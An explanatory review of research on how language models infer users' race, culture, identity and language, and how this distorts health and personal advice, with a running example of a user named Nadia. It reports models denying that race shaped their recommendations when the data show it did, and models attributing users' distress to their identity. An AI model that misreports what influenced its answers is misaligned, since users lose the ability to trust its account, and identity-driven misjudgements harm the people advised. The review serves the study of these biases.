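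Users in these conversations never mentioned their race, but the probe's predictions still changed with the topic. The effect was strongest in Gemma, where the probe predicted an Asian user 7.4% of the time after neutral conversations and 98.8% of the time after stereotypically Asian topics. In Llama, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%.

Stating an identity reduced misclassification but did not always prevent it. When the stated identity conflicted with the stereotype suggested by the conversation's topics, Gemma's probe often predicted the stereotyped group. For white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, it did so in 56.4% to 74.2% of conversations and predicted the stated group in only 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama's probe predicted stated race much more reliably, but it still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

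A probe shows that information is present in the model's internal numbers, not that the model uses it, so the 98.8% does not mean that Gemma would treat nearly all of these users as Asian. These probes were also trained on short greetings, so six rounds of Asian food and hobbies might have pushed the prediction towards "Asian" because of the subject matter alone. Stereotyped topics also shifted the researchers' second measure, the probability the model assigned to each group's name as the next word. That measure could have the same weakness, so the text the model writes is a better test.

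### What the user sees

When the simulated users asked, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, even when the probe's predictions had changed dramatically. A user who asked would therefore have learned very little about what the model had inferred.

Indirect questions revealed more than direct ones. After stereotypically Asian topics, Llama responded to a request for a story about a festival "from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop. But the effect on answers was smaller and less consistent than the effect on the models' internal numbers. When topics clashed with a user's stated identity, only Gemma consistently mentioned the wrong group more often, and only for gender. The increase was equal to between 7.8% and 26.3% of its answers.

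The true effect on answers may be larger, because the researchers counted only explicit mentions of a group. If Gemma suggested a Lunar New Year festival without using the word "Asian", they did not count the answer. A health app could similarly change a meal plan based on a user's presumed background without mentioning that background.

One of the indirect questions asked whether any health risks were more common in the user's racial group. The researchers read a sample of answers and noticed that OLMo often listed risks more common among Black people, even to users who had said they belonged to another race. These conversations were on neutral topics, so stereotypes in them cannot explain the error. The model seems to have failed to retain or use the race the user had stated.

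*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, with about 120,000 artificial requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some users stated their race, while others only mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation they volunteered for, or wrote in a dialect. The researchers used government statistics to calculate what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's group.

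Stating a race explicitly, for example by adding "keep in mind, I am Black", had the largest effect. Hinting at a race through an association also shifted the recommendations towards places with more people of the presumed race. Dialect had little effect in this experiment. When the user had only hinted at a race and the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the models answered that it had in at most 7.7% of cases.

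The models' denials that race had influenced their recommendations were unreliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 11.3% Black to users who gave no sign of their race. The average was 17.8% for Black users who were told that race had played no part, and 46.8% for those who were told that it had. The models' answers about race were still of some use, because acknowledgements tended to accompany the largest shifts.

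With every cue removed, users got roughly the same recommendations as white users, so the advice was still not neutral. White users could therefore mention or omit their race with little effect, while others had to disclose theirs to get advice that took it into account. Similarly, if a health app doesn't guess a user's culture, a minority user who doesn't disclose it gets the same meal plan as the majority.

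A user's name alone can lead a system to assign them to a culture. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examined how users' names shape LLM responses. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) summarises the result, saying that LLMs tend to link names with particular cultural attributes, most strongly for cultures such as those of Korea, India and Russia. An app that gives the model the account holder's name supplies this cue before the user types anything.

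### Correcting the model from inside

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to repair the problem, using a technique called steering. The probe's weights for a group point in the direction in which the model's numbers move when the user belongs to that group. To steer towards a stated identity, the researchers multiplied those weights by a chosen factor and added them to the numbers in ten of the model's later layers:

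New numbers = old numbers + factor × the probe's weights for the stated group

This worked very well on the internal measure. At the end of conversations full of contrary stereotypes, the user's stated group was the most probable in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. But if the factor was too large, Gemma's answer degenerated until it consisted only of the group's name.

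The repair failed for users who had not stated an identity. For these users, the researchers steered the models towards "no information", hoping to make them neutral. The stereotyped group became less probable for some attributes, but the models generally mentioned it even more often when answering indirect questions. The paper does not explain why. Perhaps the probe had learned "no information" from empty greetings, so steering towards it did not remove the effect of cues such as miso soup.

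Nadia is in this position, since she never told the app about her religion. If she had, steering could have kept the app from forgetting it, but it might also have made the app bring up Ramadan more often, which she does not need. Steering also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not normally have.

### Newer models and longer memories

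All of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Newer models might keep better track of what users say about themselves, but they might also infer more from smaller cues, so it is hard to guess whether the problem has shrunk. Two papers continue the work, both published before ChatGPT moved to GPT-6. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines how the subject of a conversation affects the answers, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports the finding in its title. If different cues lead to different conclusions, a developer who tests an app only with names could miss a bias that appears when users talk about food.

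A wrong guess about a user's culture matters more when the system has memory, because the guess can carry over into later conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested this carry-over with politics rather than culture, using ChatGPT with GPT-4o. They set up accounts for an imaginary Republican and Democrat, and gave ChatGPT each one's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. In new chats, they asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT's answers to the Republican referred more often to the economy and local matters, while its answers to the Democrat referred more often to democracy and global matters. Views that ChatGPT had stored as memories had much the same effect as views entered in the settings.

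The study used only a handful of accounts, but it shows that a remark on one subject can influence later advice on another. It also shows how hard it is to predict what ChatGPT will save. At first the researchers repeated their statements up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved nothing. After a longer discussion of abortion, it saved a detailed summary of the user's opinion, and it then saved the next statement, on diversity programmes, the first time. A user in Nadia's position could not have known whether ChatGPT would save anything from her soup recipe.

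## Why does advice miss the person when the group is right?

Even when an app identifies a user's culture correctly, its advice can impose a norm she doesn't follow, as it did with Nadia. It can also ignore a norm she does follow, as it might with Nadia's sister, who fasts. Perfect data on ethnicity and religion would not prevent either error.

To advise both women well, an app needs information on their norm adherence, meaning whether each follows, avoids or is neutral towards a norm associated with her culture. Making the app more sensitive to culture in general would help one sister and harm the other. *OpenBloom* (Hua, Daruka and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reproductive-health chatbot in urban India that gave women contraception advice that ignored the family's part in the decision. A version that always involved the family would fail a woman who wants to keep her contraception private.

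### Scoring the two errors separately

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that counts the two errors separately. It has 60 invented users, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Its cultural norms come from Mosaica, a database of cultural health profiles that experts compile from interviews with communities. The 13 Afghan norms include eating halal food, fasting during Ramadan and letting a husband or father take part in medical decisions.

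Each norm rests on one or more values. The researchers randomly assigned each user a score for every value, +1 for holding it and −1 for not holding it. The user's stance on a norm depends on the average:

Average for a norm = sum of the user's scores on its values ÷ number of values

A user follows the norm if the average is above zero, avoids it if the average is below zero, and is neutral if it is zero. For example, the norm of deferring to a male relative rests on two values, family duty and religious adherence. A user who holds both has an average of (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1 and follows the norm, while a user who holds neither has an average of −1 and avoids it. If a user believes in family duty but is not religious, her average is (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0, and the benchmark does not score that norm for her.

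This is a big improvement on a single label, because two Afghan users can now want different things, but it is still too coarse for Nadia. CCBench sets both halal eating and Ramadan fasting from religious adherence alone, so it cannot include an Afghan woman who eats halal food but has lunch during Ramadan.

GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 past conversations for each user, which revealed the user's norms through habits and manner. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Afghanistan" but allowed hints such as a mention of halal food. The models under test then answered 52 real questions from health forums for each user, for a total of 3,120 combinations.

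For each norm that a user followed or avoided, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation and checked whether the answer met it. An answer could pass without naming the culture. For example, advice to take a tablet after the evening meal suits someone who is fasting, even if it doesn't mention Ramadan.

The follow rate is how often the answers accommodated norms that users followed, and the avoid rate is how often they suited users who rejected a norm. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

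Score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate ÷ (follow rate + avoid rate)

With access to the past conversations, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5% and an avoid rate of 51.7%. Its score was the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 ÷ (0.065 + 0.517), or about 0.115. An ordinary average would have been 0.291. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate, so a model cannot score well by suiting only the users who reject their culture's norms.

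### Success by leaving culture out

The researchers also tested the models with no information about the user, and with a full list of the user's norms and stance on each.

| Model | Follow rate: no history | With history | Norms stated | Avoid rate: no history | With history | Norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 4.9% | 26.7% | 38.2% | 45.3% | 39.4% |
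| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 23.7% | 38.2% | 46.0% | 27.7% |
| LLaMA-90B | 1.8% | 2.6% | 14.5% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 0.9% | 28.6% | 43.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.2's avoid rate was 51.7% with the user's past conversations and 47.3% with no information about the user, so the conversations added only 4.4 percentage points. The 51.7% overstates how well the model resists stereotyping, because an answer with no fasting schedule and no herbal remedy automatically suits somebody who rejects both. Varadarajan and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute the models' apparent success to a "Western default".

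The most worrying results are in the column where the norms were stated outright, so the model didn't have to infer them. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.115 to 0.309, but the model still accommodated fewer than a quarter of the norms that users followed. These results suggest that even if Nadia's sister could tick a box saying that she fasts, the app's advice might still often fail to account for it.

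Stating the norms even lowered the avoid rate for most models. DeepSeek-R1 fell to 27.7%, well below its rate when it had no information at all. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps a list of norms prompts a model to bring them up, including those that the list marks as rejected. (Qwen's near-zero figures are a separate problem, since it often failed to produce a final answer when given extra context.)

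The advice was adapted less for users who followed more of their culture's norms, and the Afghan users fared worst, with an average score of 0.088. The people whose needs differ most from the default therefore got the least suitable advice.

These percentages don't estimate how many real patients get suitable advice, because the users were simulated and GPT-5.2 wrote their conversations, wrote the recommendations and marked the answers, including its own. When two people checked 50 responses, GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The two people agreed with each other only 74% of the time, so the task is hard for humans too.

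The marking was also strict. GPT-5.2 had selected questions that it rated as relevant to more than 90% of the norms, which is hard to believe when one Chinese norm is avoiding appointments on dates containing the number 4. A sensible answer about a rash could fail on several norms because it discussed only the rash. Some norms also call for tactful disagreement. For example, the Vietnamese list includes stopping prescribed medicine once symptoms subside, and a good adviser would explain the risk. The comparisons between columns are more trustworthy than the rates, because the judge and the recommendations stayed the same across columns.

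Other benchmarks can penalise good adaptation. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a chatbot that gave Indian women sexual and reproductive health information in local languages. Culturally appropriate answers failed on OpenAI's HealthBench. One piece of dietary advice lost marks for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States, and advice on breastfeeding did so for omitting US federal law. Tuning the chatbot to raise its HealthBench score could make it less useful to these women.

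### Cultural details that should change nothing

CCBench rewards a model for adapting its advice to the user. But for many medical questions, a patient's culture should not change the answer. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) tested whether it does with a counterfactual audit, which changes one detail about a person, keeps everything else the same and compares the outputs.

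One study used an LLM to add details about Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims or Southeast Asians to 150 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question had three versions per group. For example, one might identify the patient as a Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city, another might say that his symptoms started during evening prayer at a mosque, and a third would include both details. A neutral control added a sentence saying that the patient had come with a relative and shown identification. Including the original, there were 11 versions of each question and 1,650 in total. A clinician confirmed that none of the additions changed the correct answer.

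GPT-5.2 got 92.7% of the original questions right, 90.7% with the neutral sentence, and an average of 86.4% with both cultural details. With the cultural details, it scored 6.2 points lower than on the original questions (roughly nine questions out of 150) and 4.2 points lower than with the neutral sentence (roughly six questions). The neutral sentence is the fairer comparison, because any irrelevant sentence might distract a model.

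The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when a question contained both details. In one format the models gave only the letter of their answer, and in the other they first wrote two or three sentences of explanation.

| Model | Letter only: drop from original | Drop from neutral | With explanation: drop from original | Drop from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
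| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 3.7 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Llama shows why the control matters. It lost 6.7 points overall, but the sentence about identification alone cost it four.

Explanations helped GPT-5.2, Llama and the larger MedGemma, a Google model trained for medicine. They barely helped DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because it already reasons at length before answering, and the smaller MedGemma did worse with them. Asking a model to explain itself is therefore not a reliable fix. In this half of the experiment, the neutral sentence changed no answers from four of the five models, although it had lowered Llama's score by four points in the other format. That is odd enough to be worth rechecking.

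Rezaei and Shakeri's accuracy figures only weakly support their conclusion that models are more sensitive to a patient's stated identity than to cultural context. Compared with the neutral control, adding either detail alone changed average accuracy by less than one point in four of the five models. Most of the loss in accuracy came from adding both, which also meant making two changes to the question instead of one. The experiment also had no version with majority details, such as a white Christian whose symptoms started in church, so it cannot show whether details about minority cultures cause more errors than other cultural details.

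When both details were present, 43 of GPT-5.2's explanations referred to the patient's culture, and 24 of those (56%) ended in a wrong answer, though the model got about 88% of the questions right overall. Models may turn to culture when a question is already hard, which would explain some of the difference. But when the researchers read the flagged cases, they often found that the model had assumed a disease was more common in the patient's group, or blamed a diet the question never mentioned, and overlooked stronger evidence in the symptoms.

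### Explaining distress by identity

In a conversation about someone's life, an unfounded assumption can replace the person's own account. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompAIssionate Other* with 1,307 social media posts. Most expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm, while 153 were about loneliness or feeling unloved and did not mention suicide. The researchers excluded posts that already mentioned the writer's ethnicity, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

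They then added one sentence to the start of each post, such as "I'm Black", "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White". These sentences covered nine marginalised identities, four majority identities and two occupations (student and teacher), and one version of each post had nothing added. Six models answered every version under two sets of instructions, producing about 250,000 responses.

A standard safety test would have revealed almost nothing wrong, because the models' safety behaviour barely changed with identity. Within each model, the rates of recognising suicide risk and offering crisis support each differed by less than two points between marginalised and majority identities. Refusal rates differed by at most two points in all but one comparison, and no model refused marginalised writers more often.

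The difference was in how the models explained the distress. One writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent and a relationship. When the message included "I'm White", the model's reply mentioned "financial worries". When it included "I'm an immigrant", the same model wrote "your immigration status" instead, and the reply no longer mentioned the writer's problem with rent.

Another model answered a woman who feared her husband's reaction to her suicidal thoughts. Its reply was about shame over her emotions when she was described as straight, but about shame over her bisexuality when she was described as bisexual.

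Most responses did not do this, but Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the writer's distress to a marginalised identity in 4.6% of responses on one set of posts and 8.7% on the other, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. Qwen3.5-9B had almost identical results. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma showed much smaller differences between marginalised and majority identities, and Phi-4-mini almost never made the link. Gemini and Qwen were among the newer models in the audit, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself.

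The models linked distress to identity far more often for immigrants than for any other group. Gemini did so in 14% of responses to immigrants on the first set and 34% on the second. Yet immigrants were among the least likely to get help specific to their situation. On the second set, averaged over all six models, 11.4% of replies to immigrants attributed their distress to their status and 2.9% offered a resource for immigrants. For gay writers, the figures were 3.1% and 26.6%.

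The posts about loneliness matter most for an everyday health app. The models attributed distress to a marginalised identity in 5.8% of responses to these posts, compared with 1.9% of responses to suicidal posts from the same website.

The judge in this study was GPT-5-nano, and it did much better than the one in CCBench. One of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with 49. But the judge could decide only whether the post supported an explanation, so some explanations it marked as unsupported may have been true of the writer.

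### What the clinicians' instructions changed

The first set of instructions simply told the models to be helpful and empathetic. The second set, written with clinicians, told them to sort each post into one of three levels of risk and follow a script for that level. Under the clinicians' instructions, the rate at which the models attributed distress to identity fell to 0.3% on one set of suicidal or self-harm posts and 0.8% on the other. The models also offered crisis resources in 93% to 100% of responses.

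The instructions never mention identity. They probably worked because they left the model little room to offer explanations. At the highest level of risk, it had to keep its reply under about 150 words, confirm that the person was safe, point to emergency help, and give no general advice or theories about the problem. These limits are sensible in a crisis, but a diabetes coach could not use them for an ordinary conversation about a bad week.

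The instructions also made the models less likely to engage with identity at all. A gay teenager whose family has thrown him out would want the reply to take his sexuality into account, and a Muslim woman who asks for a counsellor who shares her faith would want it to consider her religion. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but leave unresolved how to keep the useful references while removing the unfounded ones.

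*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a newer version of ChatGPT. In March 2026, the researchers tested ChatGPT 5.3 with questions that 50 people had sent to a counselling website. They asked each question in its original form, with a statement that the person was straight, and with a statement that the person was, for example, gay, lesbian or transgender. ChatGPT mentioned the stated identity for 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and two of the 50 straight versions. It dwelt on identity unnecessarily for nine of the LGBTQIA+ versions and none of the straight ones. The researchers asked every question three times and counted a behaviour if it appeared at least once, which makes it look more frequent than it would be in a single conversation.

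The practical advice was mostly the same, but there were exceptions. In one question, a mother asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. In the version where the mother was a lesbian, all three replies comforted her and gave practical advice only when she asked again, whereas the original question got that advice without the delay. A gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh was told that many gay men use humour as a social shield, which was unrelated to anything he had written.

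Models can overuse any personal detail. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model explaining GDP to a retired police officer by comparing it with crime statistics. *OP-Bench* (2026) traces such behaviour to how assistants use memory. The systems it tested retrieved stored facts even when they were irrelevant, and the models then gave those facts more weight than the user's question. If Nadia's app stores "fasts during Ramadan", it could bring up fasting when she asks about a sprained ankle.

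### Compassionate othering

People make the same mistake, often with kind intentions. In *Compassionate Othering*, Bauer, Wienke and Führer (2024) asked 124 medical students in Germany to finish a story about a 22-year-old man who visits a doctor with abdominal pain. For 71 of them, the opening added that he had fled to Germany a year earlier.

When the students wrote about a psychosomatic illness, they always attributed it to stress at work, school or university for the man without a stated background, and to his flight or his life as a refugee for the refugee. They also wrote about the refugee more warmly, but only about half of the stories about him included a diagnosis, compared with more than 80% of the other stories.

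Bauer and colleagues call this compassionate othering. Othering means treating someone as fundamentally different because of their group, and here the students do it through sympathy. The stories are fiction and do not show how the students would treat a real patient. Besides the refugee's pain, the students knew only his age, his sex and that he had fled. The researchers admit that a writer given one striking detail will naturally use it.

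That objection applies to the chatbot studies too. People rarely start a message with an unexplained "I'm an immigrant", so a human reader might reasonably assume that the writer mentioned it for a reason. But if that assumption explained the models' responses, the models should have treated other unexplained details the same way. "I'm a student" is equally abrupt, and studying is a common source of stress, yet the models attributed distress to being a student or teacher in at most 1.4% of responses. They seem to have given weight to an unexplained detail mainly when it marked the writer as a member of a marginalised group.

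### From a group to one person

The best objection to this argument is that identity often does affect health. Discrimination and stigma cause stress, and Goel and colleagues accept the evidence that this stress contributes to worse mental health in marginalised groups. A chatbot that never mentioned discrimination or stigma would leave out a relevant cause, and could lead people to blame themselves for harm that others did to them.

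However, a difference between groups doesn't explain any one person's case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15 of every 100 immigrants are seriously distressed, compared with 10 of every 100 other people, and that the hardships of migration cause the entire gap. Then five of the 15 distressed immigrants would be well if they had not faced those hardships. The other ten would be distressed anyway, because of illness, debt, grief or other troubles. Migration may have made things worse for some of those ten, so it could have played a part in more than a third of cases. The statistics can't identify these people. That requires information about the individual, some of which the writer in the audit had supplied by mentioning surgery, rent and a relationship.

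Group statistics have a more direct use in diagnosis, where they can supply the starting odds. Suppose two diseases are usually equally common, and the patient's symptoms are 20 times as likely with disease B as with disease A. The odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of B. If A is twice as common as B in the patient's ethnic group, the odds fall to 10 to 1, which still makes B about 91% likely. Ethnicity changes the odds here, but it should not change the diagnosis. The models in the exam study sometimes gave more weight to an assumption about the group than to the symptoms.

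Goel and colleagues distinguish between acknowledging an identity, exploring whether it matters and asserting that it explains the problem. A chatbot could ask the immigrant who is worried about rent whether her immigration status makes it harder to find housing or get help with the cost. If she says it does, the chatbot can suggest something useful, and if not, she has lost only a few seconds. The chatbot does not have the evidence to tell her that her status is the source of her distress.

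A question can also raise something the user hasn't considered. People don't always connect their symptoms with how others treat them, so an adviser who waits for them to do so could miss the link. This is a good reason to ask about the link, but it doesn't justify asserting that one exists.

### Users who want different advice

Some people state their identity because they want the advice to change. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examined how advice changes when users disclose autism, which is not a culture but raises the same problem. The study put everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks, to six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and collected 345,000 answers. When users said they were autistic, the models more often advised them to stay home, avoid confrontation, stick with the familiar and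 not pursue a romantic relationship.

The researchers showed these results to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One appreciated the caution because she didn't want a chatbot to push her into burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged someone from asking a person out. The same participant sometimes found the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another, so even an accurate record of a person's caution would not settle every case.

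Wohn and colleagues conclude that a difference in advice does not by itself prove bias, and that users should control how their identity affects the answers. Eleven people cannot represent all autistic users, but their disagreement shows that no single setting would suit everyone.

Most of them would still tell a chatbot that they were autistic, but several preferred to describe a specific trait or need, such as being a logical person who struggles in social situations. Describing a need would work well for Nadia. Entering "I am Muslim" would give the app almost no information about her lunch, and "I don't fast" would reveal what she has kept from her family. She could instead ask the app to keep her midday reminder all year, which would give it the information it needs without mentioning religion.

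## How do language and dialect lead to errors?

Nadia could ask for a midday reminder all year, but this would help only if the app interpreted her request correctly. To act on a message, an app has to identify the language, turn any speech into text, perhaps translate it, and work out what the words mean for the user's health. It then has to reply in a tone the user will accept.

Small error rates can add up. Suppose an app gets each of the first four steps right for 95% of messages, and its mistakes are independent. Only about 81% of messages (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) would come through all four steps correctly. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), a review of translation and speech tools, points out that researchers mostly test the steps one at a time. Their results can therefore make the whole app look safer than it is.

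### Identifying the language

Briva-Iglesias gives no error rate for automatic language detection in health care. A system could instead ask users for their language, but their answers can mislead too. For *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), Huang, Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed 14 US patient navigators, who help Spanish speakers with limited English proficiency get care. The researchers did not interview patients, partly because they worried about taking information from a vulnerable community and giving little back.

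Some of the navigators' clients come from Guatemala, where people speak more than 20 Mayan languages, such as Q'anjob'al. These clients often ask for Spanish even when they do not understand it well, because Spanish interpreters are easier to find. An app that asked for their preferred language would probably record the wrong one.

Other users mix languages within a conversation or even a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. *Beyond Time Saved*, published in October 2026, describes mixtures of English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay and Tamil as normal in Singapore's clinics. Software that allows only one language per message will misread part of what these patients say.

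### Turning speech into text

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

Word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

*Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* summarises the clearest figures by race, which come from a study of home health care by Zolnoori and colleagues. With a general-purpose Amazon service, the median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Both rates are very high, and a program that makes one error for every two words spoken is close to useless. *For the record*, a September 2026 review, reports that general-purpose speech recognition has improved, so these figures may overstate today's errors. We cannot tell from them whether the gap between Black and white patients has narrowed.

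The word error rate also gives every word equal weight. If a user says "I have not taken my insulin since Friday" and the software drops "not", the error rate is only 12.5% (one word in eight), but the meaning is reversed. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review from April 2026, found that errors in negations, drug names and measurements persist across clinical settings. It also reports that software mishandled more than 94% of short "yes/no" cues. Patients often give brief answers, so a transcript with a low overall error rate could still lose the answer to a question such as "Any chest pain?"

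Code-switching makes this worse. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that speech recognition makes many errors in the words that matter for the task when clinical speech mixes languages, even if overall accuracy looks acceptable.

Software must also work out who is speaking. If it fails, it can record a clinician's question as the patient's statement, as *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) tested eight models on 30 recordings and found more of these speaker errors in medical conversations than in general ones. Extra training on African accents halved one model's errors, but medical conversations remained harder, so accent was only part of the problem. Medical conversations also have shorter turns and more overlapping speech, which the training did not fix.

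### Where AI translation is good enough

AI translation is safest for written text in a widely used language. In one study that Briva-Iglesias reviews, GPT-4o translated personalised instructions for young patients into Spanish about as well as professionals did. Another study compared AI and professional translations of hospital discharge instructions into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Only in Spanish did the AI match the professionals in how fully it conveyed the meaning and how serious its errors were.

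A third study, covering six languages, also found weaker results for languages with less digital text. But when a person corrected the AI's draft, the translations were as good as professional ones or better, and took much less time.

All three studies date from 2025, and newer models may be better at Somali. But discharge instructions are translated from English into the patient's language, while a patient's description of symptoms often has to be translated into English. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) cites reviews in which accuracy fell substantially for translation into English, especially from non-European languages. Good results with discharge instructions therefore do not show that an app will correctly interpret what a patient says.

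In an invented example from Lopez Vera, a patient uses an idiom for tightness in the chest, and the software translates it as "discomfort" when "pressure" would be closer. The doctor decides the patient can wait. A professional interpreter could have asked what the patient meant, but translation software typically gives an answer without signalling any doubt.

Briva-Iglesias finds that professional interpreters generally outperform informal interpreters and most digital tools in complex or risky conversations. AI is good enough to draft routine instructions in Spanish if a qualified person checks them. A patient who is consenting to surgery or describing an ambiguous symptom still needs an interpreter, and so do speakers of languages that AI handles poorly. When no interpreter is available for a minor question, an unchecked translation may be better than nothing. Lopez Vera allows for this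 in languages such as Spanish, but objects to making it routine.

Interpreters make mistakes too, and AI may not catch them. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (July 2026) tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical notes. In simulated English and Spanish consultations, the software copied interpreters' errors into the notes.

### Why translation is not enough

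People can misunderstand each other even when a translation is correct. A navigator from Mexico told Huang and colleagues about trying to explain the seizures of a Guatemalan pupil, who described them as "falling asleep". A literal translation could have led a doctor to look for a sleep disorder.

Navigators said that even everyday words such as "stomach" and "chest" can vary slightly between regions. They generally thought patients still understood the main points, so most of these differences cause discomfort more than danger. But the pupil's case shows why an app should check an unusual phrase before acting on it.

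Many clients cannot read Spanish or English, so translated text is no use to them. One navigator made a flyer with pictures and a QR code that played the information aloud in Q'anjob'al, but many families did not know how to use a QR code. A voice assistant could avoid both problems, but it would depend on speech recognition in a language with little training data.

Patients also leave things out. Doctors recommend that babies sleep in cribs, and families who share a bed with their baby often say they use a crib because they know the doctor expects that answer. Even a perfect translation would repeat the false answer. A navigator who knows the family can ask the doctor what parents should keep in mind if they do share a bed, so the family gets safety advice without revealing that they do. Interpreters at one clinic are not allowed to do this because they have to translate word for word.

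The navigators also saw uses for AI. One thought a chatbot could spare patients the embarrassment of describing a condition to another person, and another wanted software to flag confusing jargon during an appointment. But they were reacting to drawings of imaginary tools, and clients who fear sharing personal data might not use a real one. Navigators also mostly meet people who have already found help, so they may know less about patients who have nobody to ask.

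### From words to symptoms

An app can get every word right and still misjudge the illness. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had an LLM retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three ways: one sounded like a clinician, one brought in money and work troubles, and one used family, tradition and bodily metaphors. Another model checked that each version kept all the original facts. Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered the exam questions.

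The models got 36.5% of the answers wrong with the clinical version and an average of 46.2% wrong with the other two, an increase of about a quarter. In one case, the clinical version described a patient with no hallucinations, while in the cultural version he said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." With the clinical version, eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. With the cultural version, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, apparently treating his denial as a symptom.

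The retellings were more than twice as long as the clinical versions and often added details, such as a home remedy, but the researchers found little sign that length or extra details explained the gap. In 84 cases, the generator had accidentally attached the complete original case to the version about money and work, and the models still did 6.8 points worse, which is good evidence that missing facts were not the whole problem. But an AI wrote the stories with more randomness than it used for the clinical versions, and Singh and colleagues do not present them as portrayals of real communities. The result shows that telling a case as a story can make a model perform worse, but it does not measure how often models misjudge actual patients.

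Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having the same model first rewrite the story as a clinical case and then answer from that version halved it, but the model sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting. A health app could reduce that risk by showing users its summary of their story and asking whether it is right.

Changing the language can change the advice even when the model judges the symptoms to be equally serious. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described one patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient was 38 and had had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. Average severity ratings ranged only from 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10, but the share of answers that recommended an emergency room varied widely:

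| Language | No location given | US location given |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% |

Wong argues that the model infers the user's country from the language and applies that country's medical customs. Some evidence supports this. The rate fell from 30% to 6.7% when an English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, and to zero when it placed the patient in Mumbai. Advice based on Indian customs would suit a Hindi speaker in Mumbai but could mislead one in San Francisco.

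The guess about location cannot be the whole explanation, though, because giving every patient a US location widened the gap between the highest and lowest of the six rates from 30 to 57 points. Wong's proposed remedy, stating the user's location, would therefore replace one disparity with another. It would also send many more people to emergency rooms, which is expensive if they don't need to go.

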